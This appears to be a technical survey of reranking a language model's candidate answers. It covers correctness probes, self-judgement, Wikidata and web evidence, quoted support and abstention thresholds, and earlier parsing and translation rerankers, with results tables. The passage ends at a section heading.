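The probe helped most where the generator produced a correct answer but didn't favour it. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. (A majority vote scores zero on such questions by definition, because the researchers grouped together questions on which one wrong answer dominated.)

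On questions that the model mostly got right, the probe scored 10 points lower than the vote. A similar loss explains most of the poor result for base Mistral, where the vote got all of these questions right and the probe got 91% right.

A program can't separate the two situations by counting matching answers, because 29 identical answers may be right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues therefore trained other probes to predict the pattern of a model's answers to a question from the activations behind its greedy answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.82 for questions the model consistently gets right, but only 0.67 for those it consistently gets wrong. A program could keep the answer chosen by vote when a probe confidently predicts that the model consistently gets the question right, and use the correctness probe otherwise, but this combination still needs testing.

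Many of the answers were full sentences, so it mattered where the probe read the activations. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe should read the last token of "Hartford". On Mistral-7B-Instruct's greedy answers, a probe at that position had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for one at the end of the response.

### Using a probe on a different task

A probe trained on one task often adds little on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, which included factual questions, maths, film reviews and tests of common sense, and tried each probe on the other nine. Most did better than chance. But they rarely beat a score that needs no training, which is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability.)

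Even this modest result came from a test that favored the probes. The researchers chose the layer and token position that worked best on the target dataset, which someone with no labels for the new task couldn't do. They also gave credit to probes that ranked answers backwards, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7.

Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA without its supporting passages, and a set of questions about film roles all require a model to recall facts, and probes trained on one were useful on the others. A probe trained on one kind of factual question is therefore a reasonable starting point for another, but it still needs testing on the new questions.

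### Facts a model can judge but not produce

A probe can use only what the generator has stored. Davidson and colleagues found that, during training, models could judge invented facts before they could produce them. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences they had written for each of 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

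With more training, most of the models became good at both judging and producing facts, but Phi-4 Mini was still better at judging them at the end. The training loss can fall steadily throughout, so a developer can't use it to tell which facts a model can judge but not produce.

The ability to judge facts also declines more slowly than the ability to produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined gradually and then levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models. Later training can therefore reopen a gap between the two abilities that had closed. This might be one reason the probes of Orgad and colleagues helped instruction-tuned models more than base models, although the two kinds of model also differ in how they answer questions.

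Davidson and colleagues conclude that there are three regimes, depending on how much text about a fact a model has seen. The last column adds what each regime means for a discriminator that relies on the generator's own knowledge.

| Exposure to the fact | Can the model judge it? | Can the model produce it? | Room for reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | No | No | None |
| Intermediate | Yes | Rarely or never | Some, if the answer is in the pool |
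| Enough | Yes | Yes | Little |

The models could judge facts with accuracy well above chance, but they produced almost none of those facts themselves. Reranking helps when the generator sometimes produces the correct fact, but not as its top answer, so it is useful in only a narrow part of the intermediate regime.

The researchers found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They couldn't control what these models had seen in training, so they used facts that get different amounts of coverage on the web: S&P 500 closing prices, NBA scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For recent and widely reported events, the models could usually both judge and produce the answer. For older events, they could often only judge it, or do neither. The models never became fully able to do both for lottery numbers from any year.

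More reasoning barely changed how well these models produced or judged answers overall, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. In both model families, smaller versions had a wider gap between how well they judged answers and how well they produced them. The smaller versions also lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. A judge that accepts nearly every candidate is useful for reranking only if it still scores the correct one highest.

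A different model might make a better judge, because it may have learned facts that the generator missed. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT 5.4 overall, but when the two disagreed and at least one was right, GPT 5.4 was the right one about 15% of the time. Their errors also overlap, which limits the benefit. On share prices, models from both families were right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together over twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

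### Facts that change

When Davidson and colleagues updated a fact, the models still accepted the old answer alongside the new one, because no training sentence had stated that the old one was now false. Real updates are often like this. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

The researchers looked for the same problem in deployed models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. They asked the models whether a song had held a particular position in a particular week. Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting the song that held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference had faded for songs that held the position about five weeks earlier or later.

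An update can therefore make reranking harmful. If the pool contains both the old and the new answer, the discriminator may score them about equally, while the generator already gives the new one a higher probability. A noisy discriminator would then replace some correct greedy answers with outdated ones. For questions about recent changes, the generator's probability should get more weight, or the discriminator should be given up-to-date evidence.

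### Asking a model to judge its own answers

The simplest discriminator is the generator itself, prompted to decide whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Orgad and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that models are fairly well calibrated when they evaluate their answers this way. But calibration alone doesn't help choose between answers to the same question.

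Gekhman and colleagues found that the prompted score orders answers to the same question better than the generator's probability does. The prompted score had a higher $K$ for all three models on all four relations, and the probe had a higher $K$ still in all 12 cases. The researchers don't report the accuracy of answers selected with the prompted score.

Orgad and colleagues found that the same method was less good at detecting errors. On Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.66, or 0.74 when they asked about only the extracted answer. The lowest logit reached 0.75 without an extra prompt, and the probe reached 0.85. On maths problems, the prompted score was no better than chance.

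Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, directly tested whether 14 models could pick the best of their own answers. They had each model answer every question several times at temperature 0.7, then showed it those answers in a single prompt and asked for the number of the best one. Across four tasks, the chosen answers were significantly better than random ones in only 2 of 56 comparisons, both on TriviaQA, with LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and includes two Flan models that the researchers tested separately.

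| Model | Random answer | Answer the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 28.7% | 34.5% |
| Flan-UL2 | 52.7% | 56.9% |

These results are worse than they first appear because a random answer is an easy baseline to beat. Adding examples to the prompt, having the model explain its choice, or scoring each answer separately made little difference to the LLaMA-2 chat models.

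Two features of the test worked against the judges. At temperature 0.7, a model's answers are often similar, so there may be little to choose between. The researchers also counted any reply that didn't name an answer as if the judge had picked the worst candidate, which may explain part of LLaMA-2 7B's large drop.

The Flan models did better, perhaps because they were trained to fill gaps in text instead of only predicting the next token, though Jiang and colleagues warn that the training data differed too. Stronger models also tended to choose slightly better. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may judge their own answers better, but GPT-4-turbo's gain of 0.2 points gives little reason to assume that.

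### Reasoning for longer

A generator can also use extra computation to reason before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* found that switching reasoning on raises coverage on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether a model that already reasons recalls more facts when it reasons for longer, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They ran 14 reasoning models at several reasoning lengths on three sets of factual questions, without search.

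Accuracy didn't rise consistently for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over 6% on SimpleQA when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

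Longer reasoning made several models answer more questions, and many of the extra answers were wrong. The researchers had told most of the models to reply "I don't know" unless they were sure. With more reasoning, the share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25%, and 95% of these new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning.

In one case, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a scientist had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong answer. A discriminator that reads the reasoning as well as the answer might mistake such details for evidence.

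Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what extra computation can achieve. They consider facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model holds $I$ bits of information about which one is right. For any method that only queries the model and processes its replies,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

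If a model has 2 bits of information about which of 1,000 possible answers is correct, at least 70% of its answers will be wrong, however long it reasons. The same limit applies to sampling many answers and taking a vote. A similar argument applies to a probe, because the model's activations contain no information about a fact beyond what is in its weights and the question. Labels for unrelated facts don't help. A discriminator can still help the model use information that it has stored but failed to express, but any further improvement requires knowledge from outside the model.

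GPT-5-mini's results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, fit this account. More computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool, but without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change its accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results appear to conflict on whether a model judges facts better than it produces them, in large part because the studies obtained their judges and wrong answers in different ways.

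| Study | Judge | Source of wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Trained probe | The generator | 1.4 points above the most probable sample |
| Orgad and colleagues | Trained probe | The generator | From 3 points below a majority vote to 4 above |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompted model | The generator | From 16.9 points below a random answer to 5.8 above |
| Davidson and colleagues | Prompted model | The researchers | GPT 5.4 judged 84% of NBA scores from around 2013 correctly and produced 50% |

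The choice of wrong answers matters most. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the wrong candidates on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions. The same kind of prompted judge then did far better than a random choice among the original answers. But most of the replacements must have been easy to reject, such as a person's name in reply to a question about a place. Newer models showed the same effect in the Billboard test, where they were better at rejecting a random song than one that had held the position a week before.

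A generator's own mistakes are harder for it to reject because whatever led it to produce an answer can also lead it to accept that answer. Results on supplied errors, such as GPT 5.4's 84%, therefore can't be used to predict how well a model would rerank its own candidates, which Davidson and colleagues didn't test.

Training explains much of the remaining difference. Gekhman and colleagues compared a prompted judge with a trained probe on the same candidates from the same models, and the probe ranked them better every time. A model's activations evidently contain information about correctness that it doesn't use when it replies "True". But Gekhman and colleagues' probe improved accuracy only slightly on Gemma, and Orgad and colleagues' probe failed on base Mistral.

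Results also depend on the model, and not only on its size. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, LLaMA-2 70B chose better than a random pick, but its chat version chose worse than random, scoring 46.2% instead of 47.8%. Someone who wants to rerank a particular model's answers can't rely on results from a similar model.

### Training the judge and the generator to agree

Another approach is to train the model to reduce the disagreement between its generation and its judgements. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues train a model's yes-or-no judgements to follow the ranking given by its own generator probabilities. They take two question-answer pairs and train the model to give "Yes" a higher probability when asked about the pair whose answer has the higher generator probability. The loss has the same form as the pairwise logistic loss for discriminators, but the target order comes from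 the generator instead of from correctness labels.

This raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by an average of 31.8 points across models and tasks, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the judge. The table gives results on TriviaQA for Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Before training | Judge follows generator | Generator follows judge |
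|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the two scores | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 63.7% | 39.8% | 99.9% |
| Generator's rank score | 52.8 | 9.6 | 17.0 |

The rank score is 100 divided by the rank that the generator gives the correct answer's first token, averaged over the questions. It would be 100 if that token were always the most likely and 50 if it were always second. Training the judge to follow the generator raised the correlation, but it made the generator much worse and the judge rejected more correct answers. The Llama models lost little generator accuracy on the same task. The judge's 99.9% in the last column isn't necessarily good, because the TriviaQA test contained only correct answers, so a judge that always replied "Yes" would score 100%.

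Even without that damage, this kind of agreement wouldn't help a reranker, because a discriminator that ranks candidates exactly as the generator does adds no ranking information beyond the generator's probabilities.

Training the generator to follow the judge makes more sense when the judge is the more accurate of the two, since it could improve the generator's first answer and make reranking unnecessary. When Gemma had to name the category a thing belongs to, this training raised the generator's rank score from 19.4 to 43.1. On TriviaQA it cut the score by two thirds, so it can't yet replace reranking on factual questions.

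## Results when the discriminator sees outside evidence

When a generator has never learned a fact, its activations can't show which candidate is right, so the discriminator needs information from outside sources, such as web pages or databases like Wikidata. In the most detailed test, reranking with Wikidata raised a weak generator's accuracy by 15 percentage points and a strong one's by 1. Reranking lowered accuracy on a second dataset, where the program had to identify the question's entities itself.

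### What evidence adds and how it can mislead

Suppose the question is what year an obscure painter was born. The generator's 40 samples might include 20 different years, one of them right by luck. A discriminator that reads a page about the painter can pick the right year.

The program could also give the same page to the generator, which might then answer correctly without reranking. Reranking is still useful when a search returns many pages that lead to different answers, or when the program can't look up evidence about a candidate until the generator has produced that candidate.

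Outside evidence can introduce new errors. On the bus question, a search for "B58" could return a page about the BMW engine, which would support the wrong answer. A program that looks up entities in Wikidata could also link "B58" to the engine. Even the right page or database entry may not contain the answer, and the discriminator may then give the highest score to a false candidate that the source mentions.

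### Ranking answers by their links in Wikidata

Salnikov and colleagues fine-tuned four generators on Mintaka: two sizes of Google's older T5 model, Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They left out yes-or-no and counting questions, whose answers aren't Wikidata entities. Their method has five steps.

1. Diverse beam search produces the candidate answers.
2. For each candidate, the program finds the shortest paths in Wikidata from the entities in the question to the candidate.
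3. It merges these paths into a small graph and adds any other links between the entities on them.
4. It writes the graph out as text, marks the candidate and puts the question in front.
5. A small encoder called MPNet, fine-tuned to output 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, scores the text. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

When asked which Marvel Cinematic Universe film has Chadwick Boseman in the title role, the generator ranked "Daredevil" first. The correct answer, "Black Panther", was further down its list and had a simpler graph.

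The table shows accuracy on Mintaka. The last row gives the best result from six ways of writing out the graph, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

| Choice | T5-Large | Mistral | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's top answer | 24.0% | 46.6% | 51.7% |
| Majority vote over the beams | 22.1% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5 7B, without the graph | 41.4% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuned ranker, without the graph | 36.6% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
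| Fine-tuned ranker, with the graph | 39.0% | 51.5% | 52.7% |

The weakest generator gained the most from reranking. With T5-XL, the fine-tuned ranker reached 39.5% and a majority vote 26.8%, similar to the results with T5-Large. Reranking had little room to improve Mixtral's answers and more room to make them worse. The best linear regression reached 49.8% and the best set of boosted decision trees 44.9%, both below the score for Mixtral's own top answers.

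Without Wikidata, a ranker given only the question and the candidate answer achieved 12.7 of the 15 points gained on T5-Large and 4.3 of the 4.9 gained on Mistral. It had probably learned from the training questions which kinds of answer fit which kinds of question. Wikidata accounted for the whole gain only on Mixtral, where the gain was one point.

The prompted Qwen model also did better without the graph, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on all four generators' candidates. It beat the fine-tuned ranker on T5-Large's candidates, perhaps because Qwen can answer many of the questions itself, so a fair comparison would include Qwen's own answers. Prompting doesn't work with every model. When the researchers prompted Mistral to rank the fine-tuned Mistral's candidates, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 38.4%.

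The gains may also be somewhat overstated. Salnikov and colleagues built their published graphs, including those for test questions, from the generated answers, the true answer and Wikidata neighbours of the question's entities. If they also ranked these extra candidates, the ranker could pick answers that the generator never produced. That would help explain why, after reranking, the top three held a correct answer on about 63% of questions for every generator, weak or strong.

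The way the program writes out the graph also matters, and a plain list of links generally worked best. The researchers also trained two language models to turn the graph into sentences, but these named the candidate correctly in only 83% and 78% of the test texts. Wikidata links Louisa May Alcott and the fictional character Ramona Quimby because both are female, and one of the models described them as "both men". Even a correct sentence would not have helped, because sharing a sex with someone in the question is no evidence that a candidate is the answer.

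Training was also sometimes unstable. One version of the ranker averaged 26.1% on T5-Large over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. Two runs at about 39% and one at zero would give roughly these figures.

### When the program has to find the entities

People had already labelled the entities in Mintaka's questions. For MKQA, a set of real search queries, the researchers had a language model extract the names and took the first Wikidata search result for each.

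| Choice | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's top answer | 9.3% | 43.1% |
| Majority vote over the beams | 9.6% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned ranker, without the graph | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned ranker, with the graph | 8.9% | 36.4% |

These results don't support Salnikov and colleagues' claim that their approach is robust to the quality of entity linking. None of their rankers beat T5-XL's own top answer, and the best reached 40.2%. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 281 questions, so the fine-tuned ranker's 6.6-point loss would be about 19 questions.

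Bad entity linking can't fully explain the loss, because the ranker without the graph doesn't need linked entities and did even worse. A bigger problem may be that the ranker doesn't use the generator's order, which was more accurate on this dataset. A weighted sum of the two scores, tuned on held-out questions, could have given the ranker less influence and avoided much of the loss.

Finding the paths in Wikidata also took a lot of memory, about 80 GB per process, because the researchers loaded the whole graph.

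### Scoring answers from many web pages

*Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for choosing between answers from different passages. The system used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. It sent each question to Google Search, split the top 20 pages into six-sentence passages and kept the 50 whose words best matched the question. Gopher then wrote four answers from each passage, or 200 per question.

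The simplest score for an answer $a$ from passage $e$ is its generator probability, $p(a \mid q, e)$. A noisy-channel score uses Bayes' rule to turn this around:

$$p(a \mid q, e) = \frac{p(q \mid a, e)\; p(a \mid e)}{p(q \mid e)}.$$

If all four probabilities came from one consistent model, the two sides would be equal and the ranking wouldn't change. But the researchers estimated each probability with a separate prompt, so the right-hand side adds information. Its most useful term is $p(q \mid a, e)$, which measures how well the passage and the answer together predict the question.

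Suppose a passage names a film's director and its star, and the question asks who directed it. The star is more prominent, so $p(a \mid e)$ is 0.30 for the star and 0.10 for the director. But if the answer is the star, the question is more likely to be about acting, so $p(q \mid a, e)$ is 0.002 for the star and 0.020 for the director. The products are 0.0006 and 0.0020, so the director ranks first.

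The researchers also tried a product of experts, which multiplies all these probabilities together after raising each to a tuned power. On a logarithmic scale it is a weighted sum:

$$w_1 \log p(a \mid q,e) + w_2 \log p(q \mid a,e) + w_3 \log p(a \mid e) + w_4 \log p(q \mid e) + w_5 \log p(e \mid q).$$

The last term measures the passage's relevance, which the researchers estimated from word overlap. Gopher computed the first term, and a 7-billion-parameter model computed the other three. The researchers tuned the weights on a held-out 10% of the data.

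The table gives exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no passage | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| One answer, one passage | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Most probable of 200 answers, no passage | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| Most probable of 200 answers, 50 passages | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Product of experts, same 200 answers | 38.4% | 30.3% |
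| Most probable of 200 answers, correct passages given | 61.7% | 54.8% |

On Natural Questions, a single passage added only 1.4 points. Generating answers from 50 passages added 6.9 points compared with generating the same number without passages, and ranking the answers with the better score added another 5.7 points. The noisy-channel score also beat the answer's probability alone on all four datasets in the study.

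For 85% of the questions in Natural Questions, at least one of the 50 passages contained the answer. So on at least 46% of questions, the system was given a passage with the answer but returned something else. On HotpotQA, the passages lacked the answer 44.5% of the time, so better searching would have helped more there.

Lazaridou and colleagues also varied the number of passages, using two smaller models from the Gopher family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. With many passages, ranking by the answer's probability alone started to get worse. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the models gave high probability to wrong answers that appeared in a passage. Ranking by scores that also took the passage into account kept improving slightly up to 50 passages.

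Search also helped with facts newer than the training data, though the evidence is limited. On 80 questions about events after 2020, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 22.4%, a difference of about five questions.

### Choosing answers that come with a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, another system built on Gopher. It was fine-tuned to follow each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. GopherCite samples up to 64 answers, drawing on the search results in turn, and a trained discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, picks one.

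The reward model was trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers compared by paid raters. The raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The training loss averaged a pairwise preference loss with a loss for predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Both the raters and the model were given the quotation but not the rest of the page.

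On 115 questions from Natural Questions, raters judged 50.4% of the first answers both plausible and supported. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised this to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and evidence. On 121 questions asking for longer explanations, the same method raised the share judged plausible and supported from 36.4% to 57.9%.

The researchers also trained the generator against the reward model with reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, this raised the first answer's score to 60.9%, but the best of 64 answers reached only 74.8%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the lower score for the best of 64 could be due to chance. On the explanations, the trained generator scored highest, at 66.9% for the best of 16 answers.

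A gain of 30 points is far larger than any probe achieved on answers from memory, but it measures whether raters thought the quotations supported the answers, which is also what the reward model had learned to predict. Some of the gain may come from better quotations for the same answers.

### Why a supported answer can be false

A passage supports an answer if someone who trusted the passage would accept the answer. The answer can still be false, because the passage may be outdated, mistaken or about a fictional world. A true answer can also lack support if the program found the wrong passage.

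Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. GopherCite's answers often had support but rarely counted as true. Many web pages repeat these misconceptions, so a search can turn up support for them.

A high support score is stronger evidence that an answer is true when the source is more reliable. Suppose 90% of the answers a source supports are true, and 30% of the answers it doesn't support are also true. An answer with a 0.95 probability of being supported then has a $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.87$ probability of being true. If only 60% of supported answers are true, that probability falls to 0.585.

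A score that combines answers and evidence can rise a lot while the answers barely improve. Chen and Li measured this in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) on FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. A system gets credit only if its verdict is correct and it submits the right evidence. Chen and Li took evidence from an older search system, DCUF, and a newer one, UnifEE, and scored every combination of verdicts and evidence for 7,890 claims. The table gives averages over four trained verifiers.

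| Evidence used to reach the verdict | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| UnifEE | 32.9% | 42.0% |

Switching fully to the newer evidence raised the joint score by 9.6 points, but verdict accuracy rose by only 2.0 points. Pairing the old verdicts with the new evidence gave 7.9 of the 9.6 points. A reranker evaluated only on whether its answers are supported could show a large gain for the same reason, so graders should also mark whether the chosen answers are correct.

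### Probes that check support

The probes in earlier sections read the generator's activations, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this limit by using a second model, the observer, which processes the passage, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. A linear classifier takes the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, and estimates the probability that part of the answer is unsupported.

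The researchers trained the classifier on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported text, and tested it on another 2,700. With four different observer models, the classifier's AUROC was 0.879–0.894. When they instead asked the same four models whether any part of the response was unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418–0.728. The classifier's advantage was at least 0.166 for each model. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap, particularly for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored below chance when asked.

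The probe also worked on responses from a generator it hadn't seen in training, with its AUROC dropping by no more than about 0.02. Text-only discriminators share this advantage, but the probe ranked responses better than both kinds the researchers ran on the same test.

The headline figures are pooled over generators that make very different numbers of errors. The best probe's AUROC was 0.894 on all responses together, but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each generator. Reranking depends more on how well the probe ranks responses to the same question, which could be measured on RAGTruth because it has responses from six generators to every prompt. The probe may also do worse on short answers, because it has fewer tokens to average.

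### Declining to answer

A program that can check its evidence can also decline to answer when no candidate has enough support. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0. If the best candidate has a probability $D$ of being correct, answering has an expected value of $D - c(1-D)$, which is positive when

$$D > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should answer only when $D$ is above 0.75.

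GopherCite outputs "I don't know" when the reward model's highest score falls below a fixed threshold. When it answered 70% of the questions in Natural Questions, over 90% of its answers were plausible and supported, compared with 80% when it answered all of them. Out of 100 questions, answering all of them gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while answering 70 gives about 63 good and 7 bad. Declining the other 30 avoids about 13 bad answers but loses about 17 good ones, so it helps overall only if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one.

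A pairwise loss doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, so on its own it is poorly suited to a single threshold. The second part of GopherCite's loss, which evaluated each answer separately, may have helped.

A threshold can also fail when the error rate changes. On the RAGTruth test set, where 35% of responses contained unsupported text, a threshold of 0.5 was almost ideal for the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, and the best probe had an F1 score of 0.763. F1 combines the share of unsupported responses that the probe catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 10% of which contained unsupported text, F1 fell to about 0.40. If the probe caught 80% of the unsupported responses, nearly three in four of its warnings would be false alarms, and a program that relied on them would withhold many good answers.

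Part of the reason is that training gave supported and unsupported responses equal total weight. When only 10% of responses are unsupported, correcting the odds for this turns a score of 0.9 into an even chance that the response is unsupported. The correction assumes that the responses are otherwise similar to those used in training, so it's safer to set the threshold using labelled answers from the generator in use. At that 10% rate, though, 300 labelled answers include only about 30 unsupported ones, so the threshold will still be rough.

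## What reranking achieved in parsing, translation, summarising and commonsense questions

The experiments in this section date from 2000 to 2022 and used generators much weaker than current ones, so the gains may not be the same size today. But they are useful evidence about what reranking depends on, because they varied the discriminator's features, its training data and the number of candidates more thoroughly than most tests on factual questions have.

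### Parsing: features of the whole tree

A parser turns a sentence into a tree that groups its words into phrases. Researchers usually score parsers by F1, which combines the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of all the correct phrases that it finds.

Collins (2000) introduced reranking for parsers in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, and Collins and Koo gave a fuller account under the same title in 2005. Their base parser built a tree through a series of decisions and multiplied their probabilities, much as a language model does with tokens. Each decision could depend on only a few facts about earlier ones, and adding another kind of fact often meant redesigning the whole series.

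Collins and Koo illustrate the problem with a simpler task, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Almost every sentence contains a verb. A model that labels one word at a time can use this fact only by keeping track of whether it has already labelled a word as a verb, which doubles its number of states. A reranker receives the finished sequence of labels and can check it for a verb.

Their reranker scored a tree $y$ as

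$$\text{score}(y) = \theta_0 \log p(y) + \sum_j \theta_j f_j(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the parser's probability and $f_j(y)$ is 1 if the tree has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. There were about 500,000 possible features, such as a particular pair of neighbouring phrases or the distance between two related words. Training used 36,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, with an average of 27 parses each, and gave a non-zero weight to 11,673 features. F1 rose from 88.2% to 89.75%, which removed 13% of the error.

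Collins and Koo kept the parser's log probability in the score. They chose its weight, $\theta_0$, first, by trying values from 0.001 to 10, and found in early experiments that this step was crucial compared with setting the weight to 1. A parser does unusually well on sentences it was trained on, so to get realistic training candidates, they parsed the training sentences in groups of 2,000, each time with a parser trained on the other 34,000. The same precaution makes sense when a generator has been fine-tuned on the questions used to train its discriminator.

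Better features can also be built into the generator. Eugene Charniak's 2000 parser used many features similar to those in Collins and Koo's reranked system and was almost as accurate without reranking. In *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, Charniak and Johnson (2005) reranked that parser's 50 most probable trees and raised F1 from 89.7% to 91.0%. They used over a million features, again including the log probability. Some features compared distant parts of a tree, for example by checking whether two phrases joined by "and" had the same structure. Adding or removing one family of features usually made little difference, so the gain came from combining many weak clues.

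The table shows the F1 that a perfect choice from the list would reach.

| Parses in the list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a perfect choice | 89.7% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Even with 50 trees to choose from, the reranker did slightly worse than a perfect choice between the top two would have. The quality of the list also mattered. When Charniak and Johnson trained the same kind of reranker on lists from Collins's parser, it reached only 90.4%.

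### Translation in 2004: a thousand candidates and a small gain

Translation researchers usually measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations. In *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Och, Gildea and colleagues took an existing system's 1,000 best English translations of each Chinese sentence and tested many new features for reranking them, including several based on parsers.

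The best single feature, and one of the simplest, was the probability of the Chinese sentence given the English one, calculated with IBM Model 1, a word-for-word translation model that ignores word order. It raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.5. The base system tended to leave out important words, and this feature gives such translations a low score because the original is hard to predict from them. Running the same model from Chinese to English didn't help, possibly because the base system already had a similar feature. The noisy-channel score for factual answers, like the best feature here, measures how well the output predicts the input.

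None of the features based on grammar gave a significant gain. The researchers had expected a parser to give grammatical translations a higher probability, but on average it scored the system's own output above the human translations, because machine output contains fewer rare words. The tools also tended to analyse ungrammatical text as if it were grammatical. In a string of words with no verb, the part-of-speech tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb, because sentences in its training text usually had one.

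Combining the most useful features raised BLEU to 32.9, while a perfect choice from about 1,000 candidates would have scored 45.3. The second figure exaggerates the room for improvement, because the candidates were chosen to match the same references used to score them. Och and colleagues also chose candidates by their match with one human translation and scored them against three others. This raised BLEU from 28.3 for the system's first choice to only 31.7, compared with 40.0 when the same references were used for both choosing and scoring.

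The reranking methods that worked for parsing didn't carry over directly to translation. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, point out that a sentence has one correct parse but many good translations. A parse reranker learns to separate the best candidate from all the others. In translation, many of the others are also good, and this training doesn't teach the reranker to tell them from the bad ones.

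One method trains the reranker to separate a group of top translations from a group at the bottom, ignoring those in between. The other compares pairs of translations whose ranks are far apart, and requires a difference in score proportional to $1/p - 1/q$ for ranks $p$ and $q$. This is 0.9 for the 1st and 10th translations but only 0.009 for the 100th and 1,000th, so training concentrates on ranking the top of the list correctly. Both methods improved on the base system.

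Hasan, Zens and Ney (2007), in *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?*, efficiently produced very long lists of distinct translations, but the extra candidates didn't significantly improve the results. They concluded that such lists would need models that discriminate better between candidates. Training data was also scarce in 2004. Och and colleagues tuned their weights on 993 sentences and suspected that this led to overfitting when they used many features.

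### Translation in 2021: a large reranker with more data

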